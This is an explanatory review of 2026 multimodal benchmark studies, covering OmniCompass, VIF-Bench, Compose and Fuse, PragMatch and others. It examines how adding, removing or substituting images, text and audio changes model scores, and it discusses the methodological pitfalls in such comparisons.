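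The zeros in the first column don't prove this alone, because the image editors scored 0% even on copying, where the answer is printed on the card. They may not have understood what to do with a card. Chu and colleagues therefore trained four of the editors on each task. Copying rose to between 80% and 93%, but arithmetic and factual questions stayed at 0% to 2%, even on the items used in training. The language models that encode the prompts inside these generators answered 83% to 100% of the arithmetic questions when used as chat models. The systems could do the arithmetic in text, but the part that draws the picture didn't use that ability.

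The same pattern appeared in SenseNova, a single model that both answers in text and draws. It scored 18.7% when it drew from the fixed instruction and 96.0% when allowed to reason in text before drawing. Its picture was right on 99.0% of the items where its written reasoning contained the answer, and on 10% of the others.

Evaluators can't run this comparison on every product. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 98.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Image 94.1%, but their text steps can't be switched off, so nobody outside the companies can measure the generators separately. The scores describe what users get from the complete systems, but they aren't evidence that the generators reason in pixels. Current training methods are a more likely cause of generators' weakness at such reasoning than pixels themselves, because small generators that Chu and colleagues trained from scratch, with no text input, learned to solve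 arithmetic and word problems on the card.

### One text-only solver, several descriptions of the same picture

An evaluator can also build the text step on purpose and vary it. *How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, introduces a procedure called the Vision-Stripping Test. The same text-only language model, Qwen3-8B, answers every question and never sees a picture. It gets the question, the answer options and one of these versions of the image:

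- nothing
- the plain text that character-recognition software finds in the picture
- the output of tools that also extract tables, formulas and layout
- a general caption from a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that hasn't seen the question
- a description from the same small model after it has seen the question
- notes that the small model gathers with the tools in up to three steps.

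The table gives the solver's scores out of 100.

| Benchmark | No image | Plain text | Tables and layout | General caption | Guided description | Gathered notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench | 51.9 | 52.4 | 59.9 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 90.7 |
| MMMU | 46.2 | 44.0 | 50.2 | 55.4 | 51.1 | 63.0 |
| MMMU-Pro (Vision) | 21.0 | 21.0 | 31.0 | 34.0 | 29.0 | 45.0 |
| OCR-BenchV2 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
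| ChartQA | 1.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 |

These benchmarks depend on different kinds of visual information. On MIA-Bench, which tests following detailed instructions about pictures, a general caption is enough to get most of the score. On OCR-BenchV2, which tests reading text in images, the words alone don't help, but including their arrangement raises the score by about 30 points. Writing the descriptions after seeing the question improved them for OCR-BenchV2 and ChartQA but lowered the solver's score on the two MMMU rows.

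The solver with the gathered notes also beat the small vision-language model answering directly from the picture, for example by 45.0 to 24.6 on MMMU-Pro Vision. The solver is a larger language model and probably reasons better, so this gap isn't evidence that text is a better format than pixels.

The test also assigns each question to the first version, in the order above, that led to a right answer. On MMMU-Pro Vision the shares were 21% with no image, 5% with plain text, 17% with tables and layout, 13% with the caption, 3% with the guided description and 10% with the gathered notes, leaving 31% unsolved. These shares show changes that the overall scores don't. The solver scored 21% both with no image and with plain text. Since plain text led to right answers on an additional 5% of all questions, the solver must also have missed 5% that it had got right with no image.

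These shares overstate how much each later version adds, because every version gives the solver another try. When the solver reached the gathered notes, 41% of the questions were still unsolved. It got about a quarter of those right, while random guessing among ten options would get about a tenth. The samples are also small, with the published error ranges implying about 100 questions per version on MMMU-Pro Vision. On MMMU, they imply about 500 for the run with no image but only 100 for the gathered notes, so the MMMU row isn't a proper paired comparison.

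A text version can also contain information that the picture lacks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, asked a model 720 questions about 240 flowcharts. It scored about 28% when given the picture, 23% when given text that a model had extracted from the picture, and 87% when given the data from which the flowchart was drawn. Some of the gap between the picture and the source data may come from missing information rather than poor reading, because an audit found that 124 of the questions ask for a label, "connectedTo", that needn't appear in the drawing. The model got 123 of them right from the source data and none from the picture.

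Without those 124 questions, the score from the source data is 504 of 596, or 85%, and the score from the picture rises to about 33%. Most of the gap remains, so the model probably does read the charts badly. But the source data isn't a fair text equivalent of the picture. Evaluators who replace an image with text need to check that a careful viewer could have written that text from the image alone.

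### Varying how much the text says

An evaluator can test several wordings instead of choosing one. MathVerse did this for school mathematics, and the work with masked captions did it for translation. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to image generation, where a model must combine reference pictures of people, animals or objects into a new scene.

The benchmark gives directions for the scene in pictures, called visual instructions. Boxes on a blank canvas show where each subject goes, a small pyramid shows which way it faces, arrows show the direction of wind or light, and a photograph shows the pose. For 200 of the 1,241 tasks, the benchmark also includes the same directions in words, at three levels of detail. Most of these come from templates filled in with the coordinates and angles behind the pictures, so it is clear exactly what each level leaves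 out.

| Direction | Exhaustive | Moderate | Brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | exact corners of a box, in percentages | central, with a large size | middle third |
| Facing | exact horizontal and vertical angles | "front-right, level" | the viewer's right |
| Light | start point, end point and angle | from the upper left | from the top |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged how well each result followed the original visual instruction, even when the generator had received only text, so the standard was the same in every condition.

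Both generators in the comparison, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5, did better with moderate detail than with exhaustive detail, even though moderate detail leaves out the exact numbers. Oshima and colleagues suggest that simpler wording is easier to follow, which can make up for some lost information. Exact angles may also earn little credit, because a judge can't easily tell a face turned by 45 degrees from one turned by 35. Brief wording left out too much for Nano Banana Pro, so it followed the original directions less closely.

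Nano Banana Pro followed visual instructions better than any of the written versions, while GPT-Image-1.5 did better with written ones. Only the comparison between visual instructions and exhaustive text comes close to isolating the effect of format, because those two inputs contain nearly the same information. Moderate and brief text differ from the visual instructions in both format and amount of information.

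A generator that receives boxes and arrows sometimes copies them into the finished picture, which cannot happen when it receives only words. The benchmark scores these leftover marks separately, and an overall average would favour text partly because of them.

The wording of the text changes how much the visual instructions appear to add. For Nano Banana Pro, their advantage is larger over exhaustive text than over moderate text, which is the stronger baseline. An evaluator who tested only the exhaustive text would overstate what the images contribute, even though the most complete description looks like the fairest comparison.

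## What do per-task results show when a reference image is added?

OmniCompass, the October 2026 video benchmark with the questions about basketball players, compares text instructions with reference images across far more models than VIF-Bench did. Liu and colleagues ran 50 models on three tasks each, so the results show whether a reference image helps with one task and hurts another.

### One target, specified two ways

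The benchmark has 820 videos averaging about six minutes. Annotators wrote three questions for each video, asking when something happens, where the target is in the frame, and what happens. Each question has a text version, which describes the target in words, and an image version, which combines a shorter text with a reference image.

One of the videos is a 52-second clip of a basketball game. In the text version, the "when" question asks when Team USA player No. 7 scored her first basket. The image version asks the same about "the player in the reference image". The correct answer is seconds 48 to 50. The "where" question gives the time of her shot, and the model must draw a box around her at the start and end of that interval. The "what" question asks how many points she scores in the whole clip, with five options.

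The score for "what" questions is accuracy. For the other two tasks it is overlap, which is the time or area that the model's answer shares with the correct answer, divided by the total they cover. If the model answers "from second 47 to second 50", its answer and the correct one share two seconds and together cover three, so the overlap is 67%. A model's overall score is the mean of its three task scores.

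About 80% of the reference images show a particular person or object. The rest show an action, an attribute such as a colour, or a scene. The overall results therefore mostly reflect how well a model matches a person or object in a picture to the same one in a video.

### Results overall, by model and by task

Switching from the text version to the image version raised the overall average for 11 of the 36 models tested without sound, lowered it for 22 and left it unchanged for three. Eight of the 12 proprietary models improved, but only three of the 24 open ones did.

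Individual models moved in opposite directions on the same questions. On the "what" questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 73.3% with text to 76.6% with the reference images, while GPT-6 Astra fell from 69.4% to 65.6%. Gemini's lead grew from about four points to 11.

The table shows six of the models, with the text version's score before each arrow and the image version's score after it.

| Model | When | Where | What | Average |
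|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.6 → 33.5 | 37.7 → 41.8 | 73.3 → 76.6 | 47.9 → 50.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.9 → 31.7 | 37.8 → 38.3 | 69.4 → 65.6 | 46.0 → 45.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.2 → 30.5 | 34.8 → 33.8 | 69.5 → 69.1 | 43.8 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.3 → 22.2 | 23.9 → 25.4 | 64.8 → 62.6 | 36.3 → 36.7 |
| Keye-VL-2.0 | 15.8 → 13.7 | 11.5 → 12.2 | 60.2 → 61.8 | 29.2 → 29.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 15.8 → 11.2 | 7.1 → 6.7 | 57.9 → 52.4 | 27.0 → 23.4 |

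Keye-VL-2.0's average stayed the same when the reference image was added, but its scores on individual tasks changed. It lost 2.1 points on "when" questions and gained 0.7 on "where" and 1.6 on "what". Qwen3.8-27B gained 1.9 and 1.5 points on the two localization tasks and lost 2.2 on "what" questions, so its average rose by 0.4.

That small rise depends on how the average weights the tasks. OmniCompass weights the three tasks equally. If "what" questions counted for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, the change would be 0.25 × 1.9 + 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.2 = −0.25 points, and Qwen3.8-27B would be among the models that scored lower with the reference image. Equal weights are no more natural than these, because a point of overlap and a point of accuracy measure different things.

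When a reference image was added, 17 of the 36 models improved on at least one task and got worse on at least one other. Six improved on all three tasks, eight got worse on all three, and five got worse on one or two and stayed level on the rest. Some of these changes are only a tenth of a point, or about one question out of 820. The next table shows how many models improved on each task and the average change in points for each group.

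| Task | Proprietary models that improved | Average change | Open models that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 11 of 12 | +1.1 | 4 of 24 | −1.8 |
| Where | 8 of 12 | +0.5 | 10 of 24 | −0.1 |
| What | 7 of 12 | +0.4 | 4 of 24 | −1.8 |

Adding the reference image lowered the open models' scores by nearly two points on "when" and "what" questions but barely lowered them on "where" questions. One possible reason is that a "where" question gives the model the right moment, so it only has to find the pictured person in a couple of frames. For a "when" question, it has to recognise her throughout the video.

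Adding a reference image can raise one measure and lower another on the same task. On "when" questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average overlap with the correct answer rose from 32.6% to 33.5%, but the share of its answers that overlapped the correct one by at least half fell from 33.8% to 32.7%.

### The pattern changes when the videos have sound

Liu and colleagues also wrote 720 questions that require the soundtrack to answer, covering 240 of the videos, and tested 17 models on them. The reference image raised the scores of 12 models on "where" questions and 12 on "what" questions, but only 5 on "when" questions.

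The contrast between proprietary and open models reversed. The overall average rose for three of the seven proprietary models and seven of the ten open ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had gained 2.7 points without sound, lost 0.2. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gained the most, 4.2 points, nearly all from "where" questions, on which its score rose from 11.7% to 22.4%. It scored about 1% on "when" questions in both versions.

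The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the models and questions differ and several of the open models with sound have scores close to zero on one or two tasks. But they are a good reason not to conclude that reference images help proprietary models and hurt open ones.

### Averages across benchmarks hide even larger differences

In OmniCompass, adding a reference image mostly changes scores by a few points. Other experiments, which remove the visual input and keep the wording the same, show much larger differences between tasks for a single model.

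In composed image retrieval, a model receives a reference image and a requested change, such as "the boats are not docked", and has to find a matching photograph in a large collection. Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?*, ran eleven models on four such benchmarks, with the reference image and with a black image in its place. A query counted as solved if a right photograph was among the model's top ten. The results for one of the models, Rzen-Embed, were:

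| Benchmark | Reference image and text | Text only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCO | 86.4% | 27.7% | +58.7 |
| FashionIQ | 30.8% | 14.1% | +16.7 |
| CIRR | 70.1% | 56.7% | +13.4 |
| LaSCo | 12.8% | 13.6% | −0.8 |

The difference averages 22 points across the four benchmarks, but none is close to that average. Although CIRCO has only 220 queries, its gap of nearly 59 points is far too large to be due to chance.

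Results can differ as much between question types within one benchmark. In *Accuracy Without Grounding*, Lee (2026) replaced videos with a black screen and measured how much accuracy three open models lost on 600 questions from Video-MME, a general video benchmark. The models lost 24 to 31 points overall, but 38 to 46 points on questions about attributes such as colour and 0 to 9 points on questions about the order of events. When Lee shuffled the frames instead, accuracy hardly changed for most of the 16 open models in that test. So most of them made little use of the order of events even when they had the video.

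### Counting only the pairs a model gets right both times

A model can also get the same average on both versions of the questions while answering different ones correctly in each. OmniCompass detects this with a consistency score, which gives credit only when the model answers both versions of a question correctly.

For "what" questions, a pair counts if both answers are correct. For the two localization tasks, each pair's score is the lowest of three overlaps: the text answer with the correct answer, the image answer with the correct answer, and the two answers with each other. Suppose the correct interval is from second 48 to second 50, the text answer is 47 to 50, and the image answer is 48 to 51. Each answer overlaps the correct one by 67%. The two answers share two seconds and together cover four, so they overlap each other by 50%, and the pair scores 50%.

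On the "what" questions with sound, MiMo-V2.5 scored 59.2% with the text version and 58.7% with the image version. Its consistency score, the share of questions it got right in both versions, was 47.3%. It therefore got about 11.9% of the questions right only with the text (59.2 − 47.3) and about 11.4% right only with the image (58.7 − 47.3). Switching versions changed whether the answer was right on about 23% of the pairs, but the overall scores differed by only half a point because the two groups were nearly the same size.

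Kimi K3, the best open model on the questions without sound, has a similar but smaller gap. Of 808 "what" pairs, it answered 546 correctly in both versions, 44 only with the text, 43 only with the image, and 175 in neither. Its accuracy was 73.0% with the text and 72.9% with the image, yet 87 of its answers changed between right and wrong. Across ten models, each model answered between 10.5% and 25.1% of the pairs correctly in exactly one version.

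The consistency score can also reorder models. On the "what" questions without sound, MiMo-V2.5 beat Qwen3.5-27B by 0.5 points with the text and by 2.4 points with the image, but its consistency score was lower, at 49.0% against 53.9%. Such reordering may be unusual. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a benchmark that shows a model two related images with different answers, also gives credit only when the model gets both right. Its pair scores are always below ordinary accuracy, but they rank the models in nearly the same order.

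A consistency score can be low even if the reference image didn't change how the model works, because some models answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and answers can also flip after a change that should hardly matter. When Lee compressed the videos to different degrees, overall accuracy stayed within about a point, but about 10% of the answers flipped from right to wrong and about 10% from wrong to right. To separate the effect of the image from this instability, an evaluator would need to run one version of each question twice.

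The name is also slightly misleading for the localization tasks, where the score mostly measures accuracy. Across ten models, the score was 5.0 points below the lower of the two single-version scores on "when" questions and 5.7 points below on "where" questions. Requiring the two answers to overlap each other accounted for only 0.3 to 1.8 points of the gap, and taking the worse answer in each pair accounted for the rest. For example, if a model's overlaps with the correct answer are 80% and 40% on one question and 40% and 80% on the next, each version averages 60%, but the worse answers average 40%.

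### What happens without any media

Liu and colleagues ran a control in which four of the models with sound received both wordings of each question but no video, audio or reference image. The models' consistency scores on "when" questions were between 0.1% and 0.8%, so they could infer almost nothing about timing from the text alone.

On "what" questions, the models scored between 18.8% and 30.1%. A model that picked a random option and kept it in both versions would score 20%, while one that guessed again each time would score 4%, so the models must have repeated many of their answers. The best model was right in both versions about ten percentage points more often than a model that kept its random guess would be, which suggests that some questions or options contain clues.

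Video frames improved the consistency score for every model on every task. Adding sound raised it by another 18.6 to 28.1 points on "what" questions. Most of the score on these questions therefore came from the media. The control covers only four models and only the questions that need sound. It also removes the reference image together with everything else, so it doesn't show what the image adds to a model that already has the video.

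### A substitution, not an addition

The main limit of OmniCompass is its paired design, in which the image version of a question adds a picture but also removes words. For example, the text version of one question identifies a news anchor by her long curly hair, houndstooth jacket and black turtleneck, while the image version mentions only "the news anchor in the reference image". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the versions is therefore not the effect of adding an image alone.

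There are four possible combinations of wording and image, and OmniCompass includes two of them:

| | No reference image | Reference image |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of the target | the text version | not tested |
| Short question ("the player") | not tested | the image version |

Suppose a model scores 70% with the full description alone, 72% with the full description and the image, 40% with the short question alone, and 66% with the short question and the image. OmniCompass would report a loss of 4 points because it compares only the first and last of these scores. The image adds 2 points when the model has the full description and 26 when it has the short question, but it doesn't quite make up for the words the short question leaves out.

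GPT-6 Astra may have lost 3.8 points on "what" questions because the picture distracted it, or because it was worse at recognising a person from a picture than from a description. The scores don't show which. Gemini 3.8 Flash's gain of 3.3 points means that it did better with a picture than with words, but it might have gained more or less with both.

The comparison is still useful because people sometimes point to a target with a picture instead of describing it. The difference between the versions is the right number for a developer deciding which to offer users, but it doesn't measure what an image adds to a question that is already complete.

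*IV-Bench* (2025), an earlier video benchmark with reference images, covers only the bottom row of the table. Every question comes with a reference image that the model needs, and the wrong options include answers that would be right for a different image. The version published in 2026 has 2,560 questions about 966 videos, and the best model answered 28.9% of them correctly. *IV-Bench* also tests models without the reference images. MiniCPM, a small open model, scored better without them, while the larger InternVL models scored better with them. But no question has a second wording that describes the target in full, so the benchmark can't show whether words would have worked as well as the image.

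*TRIAD* (2026), a product-search benchmark, tests the missing combination more directly. Its text-only condition removes both the reference image and the written attributes of the pictured product, so a drop in the score could come from losing either one. *TRIAD* therefore adds a condition that restores the written attributes without the image. Adding the full description back to the image version of OmniCompass would be a similar fix.

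### Small groups and different numbers of frames

Liu and colleagues also split the results of ten models by what the reference image shows. With pictures of an action, such as a dunk, seven models did better with the image version than the text version on "when" questions (50 pairs) and nine did better on "where" questions (54 pairs), but eight did worse on "what" questions (31 pairs). One "what" question is worth 3.2 points, so Gemini 3.8 Flash's 3.2-point gain on those questions amounts to one question, and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B's 19.4-point loss amounts to six. Only eight "when" pairs use a picture of a scene, and the change on those ranged from −15.3 to +9.6 points. The pattern for action pictures is a reasonable guess to test on more questions, but there are too few scene results to suggest a pattern.

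The models also received different numbers of video frames. The proprietary models and the largest open ones got 64, except for the GPT models, which got 49 because their limit of 50 images includes the reference image. Smaller open models got 32. In a video of average length, frames are about 5.5 seconds apart with 64 frames and 11 seconds apart with 32, so a model with fewer frames may not get a clear view of the pictured player in any of them.

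Each model received the same number of frames in both versions, so frame count doesn't bias the comparison within a model, but it does affect the comparison between groups. On the questions without sound, the reference image raised the average of 10 of the 19 models that got 49 or 64 frames, but only one of the 17 that got 32. Those 17 were also the smaller models, so the results can't separate the effects of frame count, model size and whether the model is open. Frame count can't be the whole explanation, because all seven open models that improved on the questions with sound got 32 frames or fewer.

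## Why does the same redundant image help one model and hurt another?

In OmniCompass, replacing part of the description with a reference image helped some models and hurt others, but the wording changed at the same time. A cleaner test keeps the full text and adds an image that repeats it. In that test, some models still lose accuracy, while others hardly change. The evidence suggests that the effect depends on how well a model reasons from images and how much an image influences its answer when the text already settles it.

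### One fact in words, a picture and a recording

Wang and colleagues ran the most controlled version of this test in *Compose and Fuse*, the study with the fact "Erin is friendly". They tested four open models, each with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 four-option logic questions per condition. The deciding fact appeared as text, a picture or sound, or in all three forms at once. The table gives each model's accuracy. The single-form scores are calculated from the published differences.

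| Model | Text | Picture | Sound | All three | Change from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 95.9% | 79.4% | 75.0% | 84.8% | −11.1 |
| Qwen | 98.0% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 98.9% | +0.9 |
| MiniCPM | 95.0% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 94.8% | −0.2 |
| Phi-4 | 96.6% | 58.8% | 60.2% | 84.1% | −12.5 |

Qwen gained nine questions and MiniCPM lost two, so either change could be due to chance. Baichuan lost 111 and Phi-4 lost 125, which is far too many to be due to chance.

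Whether redundancy appears to help or hurt a model depends on the baseline. All four models scored 2.6 to 25.3 points higher with all three forms than with the picture alone, but two of them scored much lower with all three forms than with the text alone.

The two models that lost accuracy are also the two that do worst from the picture or the recording alone. A model that ignored the picture and the recording would have kept its text-only score. A model that answered each question from one of the three forms, chosen at random, would score the average of its three single-form accuracies: 83.4% for Baichuan, 96.2% for Qwen, 91.3% for MiniCPM and 71.9% for Phi-4. Baichuan scored 84.8%, barely above its average. Phi-4 beat its average by 12 points, so it did favour the text, but not enough to match its text-only score.

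Wang and colleagues also tested which input each model favours by giving it text, a picture and a recording that each led to a different answer. Baichuan chose the picture's answer 49.0% of the time and the text's 33.7%, although it reasons much better from text. Phi-4 chose the text's answer most often (46.1%), but in 51% of cases it chose the picture's or the recording's. Qwen favoured the recording, which did little harm in the redundant condition because it does nearly as well from sound as from text.

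In this design, the picture and the recording were always presented together, so the losses can't be assigned to the picture alone. Wang and colleagues repeated the redundant condition with only text and pictures on IsoBench, which has written and drawn versions of the same content, and the picture added little or nothing to the text score. *CrossMath* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three conditions of text, image, or both, and reports a gap between reasoning from text and reasoning from images. It also redraws its images without a border, on a beige background, or in another font and colour, so a researcher can check whether an effect comes from an image's content or its appearance.

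### A high text score limits the gain

The simplest explanation is that the text leaves little for the image to add. In *Compose and Fuse*, the four models scored 95% to 98% from text alone, so a redundant image could raise their scores by at most two to five points.

The experimental support for this explanation comes from work on translating masked captions, where photographs added nothing to complete captions but helped more as more words were masked. A ceiling can explain why a model fails to gain, but not a loss of 11 or 12 points, or why MiniCPM, which had the lowest text score of the four, kept its accuracy.

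### Does the picture distract the model?

The mere presence of a picture and a recording can't be what hurt Baichuan and Phi-4 in *Compose and Fuse*, where both lost more than 11 points when the sentence, picture and recording repeated one fact. In another condition, each of the three gave a different fact, and any one of them was enough to answer. No model did worse there than with text alone, and Baichuan scored 97.6% and Phi-4 97.9%.

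*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (Jiang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested distraction more closely. It asked models to rate how concrete a word is, from 1 (highly abstract) to 5 (highly concrete), and compared their answers with people's ratings. The rating concerns the word, so no picture is needed. The models rated each word with no image, a white image, a photograph retrieved for that word, and a photograph retrieved for a different word.

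The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical distance from the human rating, so lower is better. The set had 954 abstract and 1,128 concrete words.

| Model | Abstract: no image | Abstract: white image | Abstract: other word's photo | Abstract: matching photo | Concrete: no image | Concrete: matching photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
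| InternVL3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Pixtral | 1.56 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

For Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, a matching photograph made ratings of concrete words better and ratings of abstract words worse. The photographs tended to push ratings upwards, towards "concrete", which is the wrong direction for abstract words. For example, people gave "nature" a rating of 2.92, while Qwen2.5-VL rated it 3 with a white or noise image and 5 with a photograph. The same tendency can therefore help or hurt a model, depending on which items a benchmark contains.

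Pixtral apparently rates abstract words better when it has any image at all, but the content of a matching photograph undid much of that benefit. Its error on these words was 1.56 without an image, 1.30 with a matching photograph and 0.70 with a white image. LLaVA 1.5 had nearly the same error with every kind of image, so the content hardly mattered.

On abstract words, the matching photograph did more harm than a photograph for a different word for every model except LLaVA 1.5, where the two had the same effect. The harm therefore came from a plausible connection between word and picture, which the models treated as evidence about the word.

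Photographs also affect people's ratings. Fifty participants saw 500 words with either a white image or a photograph, and rated them on a related scale of how easily a word evokes a mental image. The photographs raised their ratings but did not cause the broad loss of accuracy that the models showed.

Jiang and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model that the image might be irrelevant and that it should rate only the word. For Qwen2.5-VL, this reduced errors most clearly on words that evoke little mental imagery. It helped slightly on abstract words, but the ordinary prompt still did better on concrete ones. This supports distraction as a partial cause, since the warning wouldn't have helped if the model couldn't discount the picture. However, these photographs aren't strictly redundant, because a picture found for "nature" doesn't show how concrete people think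 the word is.

### The picture can change the model's default answer

An added picture can also make a model more inclined to give one particular answer. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tested whether models can tell sarcasm from a simple mismatch between a picture and its caption. It paired each of 1,000 pictures with three captions: a sarcastic one, a literal description, and a description of a different but similar picture. The main score, paired accuracy, gives credit only if the model calls the sarcastic caption sarcastic and the mismatched one not sarcastic, so random guessing would score 25%.

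| Model | With the image | Text only | Image contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.4% | 47.1% | −39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.4% | 55.3% | −41.9 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 50.6% | 71.6% | −21.0 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.2% | 2.6% | +7.6 |

The captions alone are almost enough to solve this task, although it is meant to require the picture. A text-only classifier trained on them reached 99.3% paired accuracy, because people wrote the sarcastic captions on social media and models wrote the others. The picture was therefore redundant in practice, and three of the four models did much better without it.

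With the image, InternVL2.5-8B answered "not sarcastic" nearly every time. It was right on 98.0% of the mismatched captions but only 7.7% of the sarcastic ones. This bias pushes the paired score below chance, because a model that always gave the same answer would score 0%.

A model can have the relevant information and still answer this way. Mukhametsharip and colleagues also computed a sarcasm score from the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no". Given a random sarcastic caption and a random mismatched one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored the sarcastic one higher 90.0% of the time, yet its paired accuracy was 13.4%. It ranked the captions well, but its threshold for "yes" was too high. InternVL2.5-8B scored the sarcastic caption higher only 66.9% of the time, where chance is 50%, so it also had less information. Both figures come from runs with the image, so they don't show how much the image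 shifted the threshold and how much it worsened the ranking.

Asking the models to reason step by step raised the paired accuracy of three of them, to between 25.8% and 38.3%, but cut LLaVA-v1.6-7B's from 50.6% to 28.1%. The prompt mostly changed how readily the models labeled captions sarcastic. InternVL2.5-8B, for example, detected far more sarcasm with it (65.4%) but also wrongly labeled most of the mismatched captions sarcastic.

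The advantage of text alone did not carry over when Mukhametsharip and colleagues tried two more models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Phi-3.5-vision, and rebuilt the benchmark from other data. The large losses above are specific to particular models on particular captions.

### Words and pictures of words

*Compose and Fuse* suggests that a redundant image hurts most when a model reasons poorly from images. Researchers have studied that weakness by comparing models' scores on written problems with their scores on images of the same text. Because the image replaces the text in these tests, they don't directly measure the effect of adding an image to the text.

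Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, split the difference into a reading part and a reasoning part. They gave models 500 mathematics problems as text, as black words on a white picture, and as the model's own transcription of that picture. The total loss is then

text − picture = (text − transcription) + (transcription − picture).

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 50.9% from the original text, 39.9% from the picture and 52.9% from its own transcription of the picture. Of the 11 points lost between text and picture, reading accounts for −2, since the model did slightly better from its transcription than from the original, and the step from transcription to picture accounts for 13. The other three models in this test also scored about as well from their transcriptions as from the text, and five to seven points lower from the picture. So the models could read the problems, and they could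 solve them once the words were in text form.

The study also reports that Qwen3-VL-8B had read the problem correctly in 133 of its 144 wrong answers to pictured problems (92.4%). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model read 484 of all 500 problems correctly, so most errors would fall in that group whatever caused them. The model also gets about 24% of the problems (roughly 122) wrong as text, so the picture can account for only about 22 additional errors.

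Larger models have the same weakness, and it is worse on harder questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 95.9% to 93.8% on the mathematics problems and from 82.0% to 77.8% on graduate-level science questions. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, fell from 96.7% to 94.0% on the mathematics problems and from 76.1% to 66.0% on the science questions. On a different set of mathematics problems, *VisTIRA* (2026) reports that GPT-5 fell from 79.9% to 73.9%.

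### Does a picture make the model reason less?

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, attribute the lower accuracy on pictured problems to shorter answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters on average when the problem was text and 32 when it was a picture, which can hardly have been enough to work through the steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% with text to 30.7% with pictures. They also classified over 5,000 errors and found that calculation and format errors made up a larger share with pictures, while the share of knowledge and reasoning errors stayed about the same.

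To test the idea, they collected the model's own correct solutions to the text problems, paired each one with a picture of the problem, and trained the model to write the same solution from the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B then scored 92.7% on the pictures and 94.1% on the text. The training left the image encoder unchanged, so the encoder must already have been passing on enough information. InternVL3-8B, trained the same way on the same problems, also rose from 33.9% to 68.0% on pictures of questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test it had not trained on.

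Lau and colleagues disagree about the cause. They checked answer length and report that it doesn't account for their gap. Both findings can be right. Lau and colleagues included an instruction to reason with every problem, and with that instruction Qwen3-VL-8B lost fewer than five points on problems harder than GSM8K's. Sun and colleagues, who treat a request for step-by-step work as a separate remedy, found a loss of 63 points for the same model. Short answers probably cause most of the very large losses, and a smaller loss remains when the model writes out its reasoning.

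Comparisons between models fit this account but don't test it. *TokenSwap* (2026) compares text questions with versions that have images among the words. Models that reason at length before answering lost 10.1 points on average, while other models often lost more than 15. But the two groups differ in other ways too, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, still lost six points in *VisTIRA*.

More reasoning doesn't help when the difficulty is in reading the picture. *MENTISOCULI* (Zeller, Wiedemer et al., 2026) tests models on a version of Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way so that a red one can leave a car park. The cars stand at odd angles and positions, so a model can't read them off a grid. When given the size of the car park and every car's coordinates, shape and direction in words, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did as well as people looking at the picture. When given the picture, every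 model scored at or below chance on the hardest level, where people solved more than 60% of the puzzles. GPT-5.1 used about 13 times as many reasoning tokens on its high setting, but its accuracy on the pictures hardly changed.

The text gives exact coordinates, which a viewer would have to estimate from the picture, so some of its advantage comes from precision. Zeller and colleagues also did not test the text and the picture together. Their comparison does show that a model can solve a puzzle well from text and barely at all from a picture, which is when a redundant picture can do the most harm.

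Added pictures do sometimes help. In another part of the study, models that can draw while they reason received correct pictures of the intermediate steps in place of their own. With these pictures, two Gemini models scored well above the versions that reason only in text on a task about fitting shapes into an outline, but only matched them on two folding tasks. In Sun and colleagues' tests on questions about scientific articles, models scored higher with page images than with the extracted text. GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 77.3% with the images and 51.9% with the text. The researchers suggest that models see many such pages in training, whereas black words on a plain white picture are unfamiliar.

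### Redundant text can hurt too

Sun and colleagues also asked models to copy out the words in a picture and then solve the problem in the same reply. The copy adds redundant text to the image because it repeats what the picture contains. In another condition, the model copied the words in one step and received only that copy in the next. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Original text | Picture | Picture, copying first | Copy only |
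|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 75.9% | 55.1% |

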